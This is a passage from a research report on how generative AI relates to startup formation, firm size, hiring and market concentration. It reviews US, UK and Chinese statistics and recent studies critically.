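Hiring is weak while people are filing half a million business applications a month. *March job gains outshine forecasts amid inflation pressures* (Boggs, 2026) reports that the hiring rate in February 2026 was the lowest since April 2020, when the pandemic had shut much of the economy. Employers have not been dismissing unusually many people either, which fits the "low hire, low fire" pattern described earlier.

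When fewer people leave, employers hire fewer replacements, as at the support centre described earlier. This doesn't change the job reallocation rate, because replacing someone neither creates nor destroys a job. Nationally, employers hire roughly five million people a month, or 15 million a quarter, which is about twice the number of jobs that opening and growing workplaces add. Much hiring therefore replaces people who have left.

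Most business applications have no effect on hiring. At the end of 2025, new workplaces started with an average of three employees (338,000 workplaces with just over a million jobs). If the 29,741 businesses projected from June's applications also started with three employees each, they would provide about 89,000 jobs, compared with the 2.6 million or so that workplaces of all kinds add each month.

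Weak hiring can also increase business applications. A graduate who can't find work at a design agency may register a business and look for clients instead. Record applications may therefore partly reflect a lack of jobs rather than an entrepreneurial boom. The form records the kind of business and whether the applicant plans to pay wages, but the published figures don't show how many applicants would have preferred a job.

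The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 338,000 new workplaces in one quarter, while the Census Bureau projects fewer than 90,000 employer startups a quarter. The figures differ partly because the first includes new branches of existing firms and the second leaves out business applicants who take more than a year to hire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also acknowledges that changes in employers' records can make it overstate openings and closings. Following each series over time is safer than combining them.

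### The United Kingdom

UK official statistics also show business creation falling in the early 2020s, with no clear break when ChatGPT appeared. The Office for National Statistics put the business birth rate at 12.4 percent in 2021, 11.5 percent in 2022 and 11.0 percent in 2023. More of the decline came in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only a month, than in 2023. The business death rate also fell, from 11.8 percent in 2022 to 10.8 percent in 2023.

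The British rates can't be compared directly with American ones. The Office for National Statistics counts businesses registered for value added tax or as employers, including some with no employees. Its measure is therefore broader than a count of American employer startups but narrower than a count of applications. In each country, though, the decline began before many firms could have been using generative AI and continued afterwards.

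### Has dynamism fallen since 2022?

The US job reallocation rate, a measure of business dynamism, fell by only about 0.4 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, to 11.4 percent. It has also fallen since 2022, but that comparison is misleading because employers were still expanding after the pandemic in 2022. From 2015 to 2019, the rate fell by a little under 0.1 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 11.2 percent in 2025, so the decline since 2019 has been no faster than the earlier one. Four years is a short period for estimating a trend, and a different starting year would change the projection somewhat, but a new cause isn't needed to explain these figures.

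Business applications, one measure of dynamism, have risen, but most of the increase came before ChatGPT. The entry rate is the most direct measure of whether fewer new companies are being started, but official statistics don't yet show whether it has fallen. The closest timely substitute is the number of jobs at newly opened workplaces, which has fallen much less than the number at expanding ones.

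These totals can't show how much AI has contributed, partly because its effects may be small compared with ordinary fluctuations. During 2025, openings added between 1.53 and 1.64 million jobs a quarter. If AI had helped new businesses add 50,000 jobs a quarter, or prevented them from adding that many, nobody could have recognised the difference in the total. AI could also have done both in different industries, with the effects cancelling out.

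Breaking the figures down by industry doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The information sector, which is highly exposed to AI, lost a net 84,000 jobs in 2025 and lost more jobs than it added in every quarter. But manufacturing, where AI can do much less of the work, lost 202,000. The information sector also includes telephone companies, film studios and newspapers, which had been cutting jobs for other reasons. Employers' unemployment insurance reports don't cover AI use, and founders applying for a tax number aren't asked how they intend to do the work.

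## Studies linking generative AI to new firms and their size

Official counts don't record which founders use AI, so researchers have compared business creation before and after ChatGPT's release in industries or places where AI should be most useful with that elsewhere. Most found that more firms started where AI should be more useful, and that the new firms were smaller. But estimates of the increase range from about 4 percent to more than 20 percent, and some of the comparisons may reflect something other than AI.

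### Business applications by sector

Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared US business applications in 19 broad sectors between October 2022 and March 2026. Applications rose 46 percent in professional services, which are highly exposed to AI, and 7 percent in construction, which is not. Across all sectors, growth was 15 percentage points higher for each extra point on an exposure index that runs from −2 for farming to 2 for finance. One small sector, the management of companies, strengthens this pattern because its applications nearly doubled. Recalculating from the published figures without that sector lowers the difference to about 10 percentage points for each index point.

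Business applications grew slightly faster in sectors exposed to generative AI for a few months in early 2023, then the difference faded for about a year. It returned in spring 2024 and has been statistically significant in every month since May 2024, growing through the end of the data. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

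AI is an unlikely cause of the early rise, since very few US firms were using it then. It is a more plausible cause of the later rise, because the tools had improved and more people were using them. Gallacher suggests that AI agents may have contributed, but agents were still rare in spring 2024.

Remote work is a serious alternative explanation here, as it was for junior hiring. Across the 19 sectors, AI exposure and the share of jobs that people can do from home have a correlation of 0.91, so there are too few sectors to separate the two. Gallacher repeated the test with 82 narrower industries. On its own, AI exposure predicted growth 16 points higher for each index point. When the regression also included suitability for remote work, the AI estimate turned negative and was indistinguishable from zero, while remote work still strongly predicted growth.

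Gallacher argues that suitability for remote work is almost a by-product of AI exposure, so controlling for it removes part of the effect under study. But many people learned to work from home during the pandemic, and that alone could have led some of them to start a consultancy or an online shop. This regression provides no evidence that AI had an additional effect.

Many of the new applicants don't expect to employ anyone. Applications that include a date for paying the first wages fell over the period, although total applications rose. These applications fell less in sectors more exposed to AI, but Gallacher's fitted line implies a drop of about 5 percent even in finance, the most exposed sector.

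### How many more firms

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, report a much larger effect. They scored US industries by how often people used Claude for the tasks of each industry's occupations, then compared the more exposed half with the less exposed half. They used data on official business applications and Data Axle, a commercial database of businesses. The table shows the extra growth in the more exposed industries after 2022, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

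| Measure | Extra growth, in log points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All business applications | 3.8 | 0.7 to 6.9 |
| Projected employer startups within a year | 5.6 | 1.3 to 9.9 |
| New firms in Data Axle | 21.2 | 3.8 to 38.6 |

The study's headline finding, that exposed industries had 20 percent more startup formation, comes from the last row. The interval around that estimate is wide enough to include effects as small as those in the official data.

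The Data Axle estimate is also a poor guide to the total number of new firms, because a tiny industry influences it as much as a huge one. Suppose one industry goes from one new firm a year to two, and another goes from 700 to 710. The method, which takes the logarithm of the count plus one, gives an average increase of 21 log points, but the total rises only 1.6 percent, from 701 to 712. Small counts are common in the data, where the median industry has seven new firms a year.

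The sample also covers only about 18,000 new firms a year, roughly a twentieth of the employer startups that the Census Bureau projects. If Data Axle's coverage of new software companies has improved more than its coverage of new cafés, its data will show a boom in exposed industries even if none took place. The official estimates of 4 to 6 percent are safer to rely on.

Bena and colleagues have direct evidence that AI is involved in some of this entry. They took startups listed on Crunchbase, a database of young companies used by investors, and searched websites, job advertisements and interviews for signs that the startups used AI or sold products built on it. Among those founded since 2023 that they could classify, 43 percent sold such products. The share rose fastest in the most exposed categories. The companies selling these products couldn't exist in their present form without generative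 AI, but some of their founders would probably have started a different software company instead.

They also checked whether exposed industries were simply recovering from pandemic closures. The results did not change when they allowed industries with many closures in 2020 and 2021 to follow their own trends. This check does not account for remote work, which helped some industries that the pandemic had never closed.

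A University of Chicago dissertation, *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), puts the increase at just over 10 percent. Its exposure score is better suited to the question because it measures how far AI can help with the early tasks of starting a business, as described in handbooks and case studies, rather than with the tasks of existing employees. The increase was concentrated in industries where founders need to experiment, which suggests that AI made it cheaper to try out an idea. However, the industries that score highly may still be those that suit remote work.

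### Registrations in China

The largest study of new firms, *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), covers 12.8 million Chinese registrations from 2021 to 2024. Cai, Gu and colleagues divided China into hexagons of about five square kilometres. They treated a hexagon as highly exposed if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, reasoning that people with AI skills would be quickest to use the new tools. About 6 percent of hexagons qualified.

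After ChatGPT's release, highly exposed hexagons gained about five more new firms a quarter than other hexagons in the same city. Multiplying 5.04 firms by 10,183 hexagons and eight quarters gives about 410,000 firms, or 6 percent of all Chinese registrations in that period. When Cai and colleagues capped extreme values across the whole sample, the estimate fell to 2.5 firms, which would halve the national contribution to 3 percent. The calculation also assumes that exposed hexagons didn't attract founders from neighbouring ones. A founder who registers in a technology district instead of the next hexagon widens the gap between the two without adding a firm to the national total.

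In China, the effect of ChatGPT's release is especially hard to separate from the effect of reopening, because the government abandoned its zero-COVID restrictions days later, in December 2022. Comparing hexagons within a city removes the effect of anything that helped the whole city equally, but reopening probably helped busy commercial districts more than the outskirts. Retail alone accounts for about a third of the estimated increase, and catering and entertainment also grew, as one would expect after a reopening. ChatGPT was also officially unavailable in mainland China, and Chinese companies did not start launching their own chatbots until 2023.

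Some of the study's checks support AI as the explanation for the extra growth. Districts that were strong in other kinds of patents had almost no extra growth, and the main result was similar when the researchers compared each exposed hexagon with the five nearest ones that had no AI patents. These checks make a general boom in innovative or central districts a less likely explanation, but they can't fully separate the effect of AI from that of reopening.

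New firms also became smaller when measured by registered capital, the money that owners pledge to the company, not by staff numbers. In exposed hexagons, registrations of small firms, those with registered capital below one million yuan, rose by 7.7 a quarter, and those of large firms fell by 3.1. A company law in force since July 2024 gives owners five years to pay what they pledge, which discourages large pledges. The law may have contributed to the shift late in the period, but the shift began well before it. The number of executives, the closest measure of team size, fell by only 0.016 from an average of about two.

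### Jobs lost and gained among startups

AI may reduce the staff that each new firm needs, so more firms don't necessarily mean more jobs. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) used employees' online profiles to follow 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. For each startup, they calculated the share of tasks that AI could do just before ChatGPT's release. Employment fell by 7.5 percent at a startup where that share was 100 percent, relative to one where it was zero. At the median startup, the fall was 3.1 percent. The startups had an average of 11 employees, so this is about one job for every three startups.

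The decline appeared within two quarters and mainly affected junior staff and hands-on roles such as coding and analysis. Startups whose founders had computer science degrees cut staff far more than others, which fits an AI explanation because those founders could adopt the tools fastest. The result also held up under the test that undermined Gallacher's, with an estimated fall of about 6 percent even after Gupta and colleagues controlled for remote work, offshoring and technology jobs together.

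At larger employers, reduced hiring explains most of the decline in young people's jobs, but these startups lost staff mainly because more people left. At a fully exposed startup, the departure rate rose by about a quarter, while hiring hardly changed. The panel appears to include startups even after their last employee has left, so closures may account for some of the departures. The drop also began in the first three months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were laying people off for other reasons. The researchers compared startups in the same industry and state at the same time, which removes much but not all of that influence.

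Departures followed by at least six months without a recorded job became more common at exposed startups, as did moves into lower-paid jobs. The data come from online profiles, which don't show whether someone with a gap was looking for work. Pay is estimated from job title, seniority, employer and place, so "lower-paid" jobs are those that usually pay less.

At full exposure, startups' code contributions to GitHub, a site where developers store and share software, rose by 64 percent, and their chance of raising venture capital rose by 21 percent. The increase in code probably overstates the gain in useful output, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code. Investors' enthusiasm for AI may have contributed to the higher chance of funding.

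Gupta and colleagues examined whether startups replaced the lost jobs by comparing 8,665 markets, each a combination of industry and state, up to February 2025. The table shows how the more exposed half of these markets changed relative to the rest.

| | New startups | All startups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of startups | +6% | +1% |
| Average number of employees | −7% | −4% |
| Total jobs | +5% | −0.5% |

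The fall of 0.5 percent in total jobs is too small to distinguish from zero, so the researchers conclude that new startups largely offset the losses at existing ones. But the figures are hard to reconcile. If there are 6 percent more new startups and they are 7 percent smaller on average, they should provide about 1 percent fewer jobs, not 5 percent more. The same calculation for all startups gives a loss of 3 percent. Averages across markets of very different sizes needn't multiply exactly, but a 3 percent loss would mean that new startups had replaced far fewer of the lost jobs.

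Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, described the result in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* as "not more jobs, but more firms". Even a complete offset would involve few people, since the startups in the main sample employ about a million people, less than 1 percent of American workers. The result therefore can't show whether new firms replace jobs lost at banks or insurers. The new jobs also may not suit those who lost the old ones, since the share of managers rose by half a percentage point.

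Bena and colleagues, by contrast, report net job growth. In official data that cover all kinds of employers, employment at firms less than two years old grew 7.4 percent more in exposed industries, and average monthly earnings there rose by about 5 percent. The increase in the number of firms therefore seems to have outweighed their smaller size. But the confidence interval for employment runs from a loss of about 1 percent to a gain of about 17 percent. Older firms showed no clear change.

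Firms under two years old employ less than a tenth of private-sector workers, so a 7.4 percent gain at those firms would add less than 1 percent to total employment. That could matter for the workers concerned, but it is too small to offset a large loss elsewhere.

### The one-person company

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that technology executives are betting on when the first one-person company will be worth a billion dollars. Averages across firms cannot rule out such a company, since a single example would prove it possible. It is easier to test the broader claim that AI lets one person do the work of a founding team, so that new companies no longer need employees.

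Startups have become smaller, but most still have more than one person. In Bena and colleagues' sample of Crunchbase startups, those in the more exposed half of categories had about one employee fewer at the end of their first year than they would otherwise have had, compared with an average of 4.6. The average size of companies selling products built on AI, where one would expect the largest change, fell from 4.7 people to 3.9. One-person startups became more common in exposed categories, but they were hardly new, since at least a quarter of all startups in the sample had only one person.

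In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people introduce new apps and other digital products. Launches rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2023 and had almost doubled by 2025. Launches by solo founders grew nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams, and solo founders gained most in categories that teams used to dominate, such as financial technology.

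This comparison exaggerates the growth in solo activity if some founders switched from working in a team to working alone. Suppose a site has 100 solo launches and 100 launches by pairs. If ten of the pairs split up and each person launches a product alone, the site will have 120 solo launches and 90 by pairs. The ratio of solo to team launches will have risen by a third, although the same people are involved. Such a switch would still support the claim that founders need partners less than before.

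Most solo launches seem to be brief experiments. The share with no update on the site within a year was already 95.1 percent before ChatGPT and rose to 97 percent afterward, so AI accounts for at most a small part of it. But a founder may keep improving a product without posting about it.

Solo founders haven't gained at the top of the site's daily rankings, which depend on users' votes and comments. Teams' share of the top ten rose from 50 to 53 percent, with the largest gains among teams of five or more. Across all launches, their share fell by two percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI makes it easier to start alone but that the best products still need several people's knowledge.

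Part of the teams' gain may reflect tougher competition. In 2022 the site had about 80 launches a day, so roughly one in eight could reach the top ten. With twice as many launches, only one in sixteen can. Teams already made up 38 percent of the top 30 but half of the top ten, so their share of the top ten could rise as it became harder to reach, even if AI helped everyone equally. Larger teams may also have more friends to vote for them.

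Solo founders still took 47 percent of the top-ten places, so one person can make a product that many people like. Launch-day votes don't show whether that person can run a lasting company alone. The existing evidence supports slightly smaller teams and many more solo attempts, but not the disappearance of employees.

### Founders who can't find jobs

Some people may be starting businesses because they can't find jobs. The timing is consistent with this, since business applications in exposed sectors pulled ahead of those in other sectors again in 2024, when hiring was already slow. If so, the rise in new firms would be partly a result of job losses rather than an offset to them.

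Bena and colleagues studied founders with online profiles. After 2022, founders in categories exposed to generative AI became more likely to come from fast-growing employers. They did not become more likely to come from shrinking employers or to take a pay cut. They were less likely to have been managers, but they had earned as much as other founders and had as many years of experience. These findings suggest that they started firms to pursue an opportunity.

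Gupta and colleagues also found no clear increase in the number of people leaving exposed startups to found a company. They estimate that such people made up about 6 percent of the additional departures, with the upper end of the confidence interval at about 18 percent. Some displaced workers could therefore have become founders, but most did not.

Both studies use databases of companies that might interest investors, where people who start firms out of necessity are least likely to appear. A graduate who registers as a freelance designer after a year of failed job applications has no reason to be listed on Crunchbase and may have no previous employer to study. The official counts, with half a million applicants a month, could still include many such people. Bena and colleagues cite research by Bao, Lou and Sun on the technology sector, where AI may have pushed people who lost their jobs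 into starting firms. Linking business applications to unemployment claims would show how common this is.

### Survival

Nobody yet knows how many of the additional firms will last. The most encouraging evidence comes from the dissertation *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship*, which finds that firms founded after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI is useful were more likely to survive, grew faster and attracted more educated workers. But the oldest of these firms were only about three and a half years old when the dissertation appeared. Many had also existed only during an AI investment boom, when young companies could raise money more easily than they may later.

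The number of firms in the long run depends as much on survival as on entry. Suppose 1,000 firms used to start in an industry each year and half lasted five years, leaving 500. If AI raises the number of new firms by 10 percent but only 45 percent last five years, 495 will remain, slightly fewer than before even though more firms started.

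## Whether AI favours large established firms

Business dynamism can decline even as more firms start, if few of the new ones grow large enough to threaten established leaders. The main reason to expect this from AI is that large firms have more data, capital and skilled staff. A supermarket chain has far more sales records to feed an AI system than a corner shop. It can also spread the cost of adapting the system over more sales. A $1 million project costs 0.1 percent of annual revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion, but 10 percent at one with $10 million.

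Large firms also recruit most of the AI specialists. In late 2025, 1 percent of companies posted almost 90 percent of the AI-related job advertisements on Indeed, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Large companies post more advertisements of every kind, which explains part of that figure, but only about one company in 20 posted any that mentioned AI.

Chatbots weaken these advantages. A small firm can pay monthly for a language model already trained on other people's text, without employing anyone to build it. AI therefore favours large firms more if the gains come from what a firm adds to the model than if they come from the model itself.

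### How knowledge spreads from leaders to followers

Large firms had advantages long before AI, but their rivals could learn from them and catch up. Akcigit and Ates argue in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2020) that this learning has weakened since the 1980s, and that this is the main cause of the long decline in dynamism.

In their model, each industry has a leader with low costs and a follower with higher ones. If the leader can make a product for $80 and the follower for $100, the leader can charge just under $100 and keep almost $20 a unit. If the follower learns to make it for $88, the leader can keep only $8. Both firms spend on research, the follower to overtake and the leader to stay ahead, and they spend the most when their costs are nearly equal.

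If followers learn from leaders more slowly, the gap between them widens, and followers invest less because they have little chance of catching up. Potential founders see a dominant leader and stay out, and the leader, facing less competition, experiments less too. As a result, prices rise further above costs, profits take a larger share of income, and fewer jobs move between firms.

Akcigit and Ates fitted the model to the American economy of the early 1980s, then changed corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entry and the speed of learning. The table shows how much of each of the model's trends from 1980 to 2010 comes from slower learning.

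| Trend | Share due to slower learning |
|---|---|
| Rising market concentration | 96.2% |
| Rising markups (prices relative to costs) | 84.2% |
| Falling labour share of income | 78.7% |
| Falling employment share of young firms | 71.2% |
| Falling entry rate | 50.6% |

These percentages describe the decline in a model that Akcigit and Ates calibrated to match trends such as falling entry. They did not directly observe knowledge spreading more slowly, but they have separate evidence from patents. The 1 percent of firms with the largest patent holdings bought 30 percent of traded patents in the 1980s and 55 percent by 2010. Leading firms may have used those patents to prevent copying by rivals, but patents also reward invention.

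AI would worsen the decline if leaders gained from it in ways followers couldn't copy, for instance by training systems on private records. It would help reverse the decline if it gave followers the leaders' know-how. The customer support study described earlier is encouraging, because the least skilled agents gained most from the AI assistant. But those agents all worked for one company. For weaker firms to catch up in the same way, a supplier would have to sell them a tool that contained stronger firms' know-how.

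*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents a model in which AI gives firms access to knowledge far from their own field. New products then displace old ones faster, which is the opposite of what Akcigit and Ates describe. But inventors have less time to profit before newer products displace theirs, so the reward for radical inventions shrinks.

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) estimate in *AI, Productivity, Innovation* that AI raised productivity by 8.87 percent at firms that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7 percent at those that did not. These effects would weaken competition if the adopters were already ahead, and strengthen it if they were catching up. Both may be happening, since Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was higher at more productive firms and at younger firms.

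### The San Francisco Fed model

Concentration could also rise and then fall as AI spreads. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) derive this result in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In their model, firms differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. AI and staff with AI skills then do part of the work of other employees. Only firms above a certain level of productivity sell enough to recover the fixed cost, so the largest adopt first.

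When AI becomes cheaper, the large firms that already use it cut their costs and take sales from other firms. Some smaller firms also find AI worth paying for and win sales back. At first, few of them can afford it, so the large firms' share of sales grows. Later, so many smaller firms adopt AI that the large firms' share falls.

An invented industry of ten firms shows the pattern. The largest firm starts with 28 percent of sales and the other nine have 8 percent each. Suppose each firm's new share is proportional to its old sales, multiplied by 1.25 if it uses AI.

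| Firms using AI | Largest firm's share of sales |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Only the largest | 33% |
| The largest and three others | 31% |
| All ten | 28% |

In this example, concentration falls from its peak but never drops below where it began.

Lowering the fixed cost of adopting AI has a similar effect to lowering the price of AI itself. Existing users gain little because they have already paid the fixed cost. The first new adopters are still among the largest 10 percent of firms, so that group's share of sales rises at first, then falls once adoption spreads to smaller firms.

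In the calibrated model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues aimed to match the Census Bureau's adoption rate of 18 percent for late 2025, but adoption in the fitted model is 15.2 percent. This puts the model economy almost exactly at the peak, so any further adoption lowers concentration. Actual adoption has since reached 24.6 percent.

### What the predicted fall depends on

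The prediction depends heavily on what counts as adoption. In the model, an adopter pays to reorganise and employs people with AI skills. The Census figure of 18 percent includes firms that may only have used AI to draft a few emails, and the Bureau's older, narrower question gave about 10 percent. If the lower figure is closer to adoption as defined in the model, the economy may not have reached the peak yet. Fitting the model to a different rate could also move the peak.

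Where the peak falls also depends partly on how Firooz and colleagues measure concentration, mainly as the sales share of the largest 10 percent of firms. Because firms in the model adopt in order of productivity, every adopter belongs to that group until adoption passes 10 percent. Adoption by smaller firms can take sales from the group only after that point. Concentration still rises and then falls when the researchers use the top 1 percent instead, so that pattern is more robust than the 15 percent figure.

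The model also has a fixed number of firms selling goods, and none open or close. Firooz and colleagues use "entry" by smaller firms to mean that existing firms start using AI. A fall in concentration in this model therefore does not imply more startups or a higher job reallocation rate. The model also omits the process at the centre of Akcigit and Ates's explanation, in which followers learn from leaders over time.

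The main version of the model also leaves out the data advantage. It assumes that all users rent the same AI and that their own records don't improve it. When Firooz and colleagues relaxed this assumption, concentration still rose and then fell. This makes the result more credible, but they tested only one strength of the data advantage, and a larger one might have changed the pattern.

In the model, the average markup of price over cost keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall, so lower concentration wouldn't necessarily mean lower prices relative to costs. Larger firms charge higher markups because their customers are less sensitive to price. At the calibrated values, a firm of roughly average size charges 16 percent above cost and one selling twice as much charges 20 percent. As AI gets cheaper, the firms using it keep part of the saving, which pushes the average markup up.

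### AI use by firm size

The newest Census figures show a smaller advantage for large firms than the one built into the model. Willison averaged the results for each firm size across the six surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

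If firms adopted strictly in order of size, nearly all the largest would use AI before any of the smallest did. Instead, most large firms don't report using it and almost a quarter of the smallest do. The smallest firms even report slightly more use than those with 5 to 19 employees, though a difference of one or two points may be noise. In Census data from 2017 and 2018, before ChatGPT, AI use rose with firm size, according to Dinlersoz, in *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?*

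Small firms are not clearly catching up with large ones. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In May, 37 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with under 20 percent of those with up to four. By October, both rates had risen, and the gap was still about 17 percentage points.

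Payment records show a similar pattern. In data from the payments company Ramp, reported in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), paid AI is spreading fastest at medium-sized and large businesses. Small businesses lag, but the data exclude free tools, which may matter more to them. Newer small businesses are quicker to pay for AI. In JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, 1.6 percent of firms that started in 2023 paid for an AI tool in their first month, compared with 6.5 percent of those that started in 2025.

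The Census survey counts light and heavy users of AI the same way, so small firms could match large ones in its figures and still fall behind. In the European study by Aldasoro and colleagues, productivity gains were mainly at medium and large firms.

### AI investment and industry concentration

Research by Tania Babina and colleagues found that American industries where AI staff became more common between 2010 and 2018 also became more concentrated. AI in those years mostly made predictions from a company's own data, and firms needed specialists to build it, so the finding can't be applied directly to chatbots.

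Firooz and colleagues reproduced it using job advertisements that ask for AI skills, then repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2025. The table compares industries whose growth in the share of advertisements asking for AI skills differed by one standard deviation.

| Difference in the industry with more AI growth | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
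| Average markup | +5.2% | +4.2% |

The later estimate for the top firm's share has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −2.4 to +2.6 points, which excludes the earlier result. The link between AI and concentration has weakened, although markups still rose more where AI hiring grew.

Firooz and colleagues see this as consistent with their model, but the timing doesn't fit well. For most of 2019 to 2025, so few firms used AI that adoption was probably still below the level at which concentration peaks in the model, which means concentration should have been rising. The data also cover only publicly listed companies, so they can't show small private firms taking sales from large ones. The pandemic changed market shares during the period for reasons unrelated to AI.

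A different explanation is that AI itself changed. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, cited by Firooz and colleagues, found that cheaper cloud computing favoured large firms with a lot of data, while the advances behind modern language models helped smaller firms and reduced concentration. This would explain why results from the 2010s no longer hold, even if there was no turning point in adoption.

Large firms could still pull ahead slowly. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that studies reach different conclusions partly because some measure the invention of AI and others its use. Babina reports that listed American companies that invested more in AI staff had faster productivity growth from 2018 to 2024, by about one percentage point a year for each standard deviation of investment. The gains took several years to build up. If the same delay applies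 to generative AI, data up to 2025 would miss most of its effect on competition.

### The companies that supply AI

Nearly all this evidence concerns firms that use AI. Concentration among the firms that supply it is a separate matter, since either group could be concentrated while the other is competitive. For example, a thousand competing law firms could rent the same model from one developer.

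The leading supplier can change. In the Ramp data, OpenAI's share of paying businesses levelled off after 2025 while Anthropic's grew quickly, making Anthropic the most widely used of the providers that FRED Blog tracks. Customers can evidently switch or pay for both, but one large developer overtaking another doesn't make the market less concentrated. The figures exclude free use of Google's Gemini and AI features built into other software, so they are not market shares.

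Firooz and colleagues assume that new AI suppliers can enter whenever they expect to cover their costs. With their parameters, halving the number of suppliers raises the overall price of AI to users by 41 percent if each supplier's own price stays the same. The smallest users would give up AI first. If adoption had already passed the level at which concentration among users peaks, concentration would then rise again. Their forecast therefore depends on a competitive supply of AI as well as on wider adoption.

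The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* finds no significant link between the use of older, non-generative AI and market power. But it also finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation takes place, and that markups have grown faster at firms that patent AI, particularly in information and communication technology. AI startups are numerous and attract plenty of venture capital, but large incumbents often buy them. An acquired startup may have added to the entry rate when it was founded, but it is no longer an independent rival.
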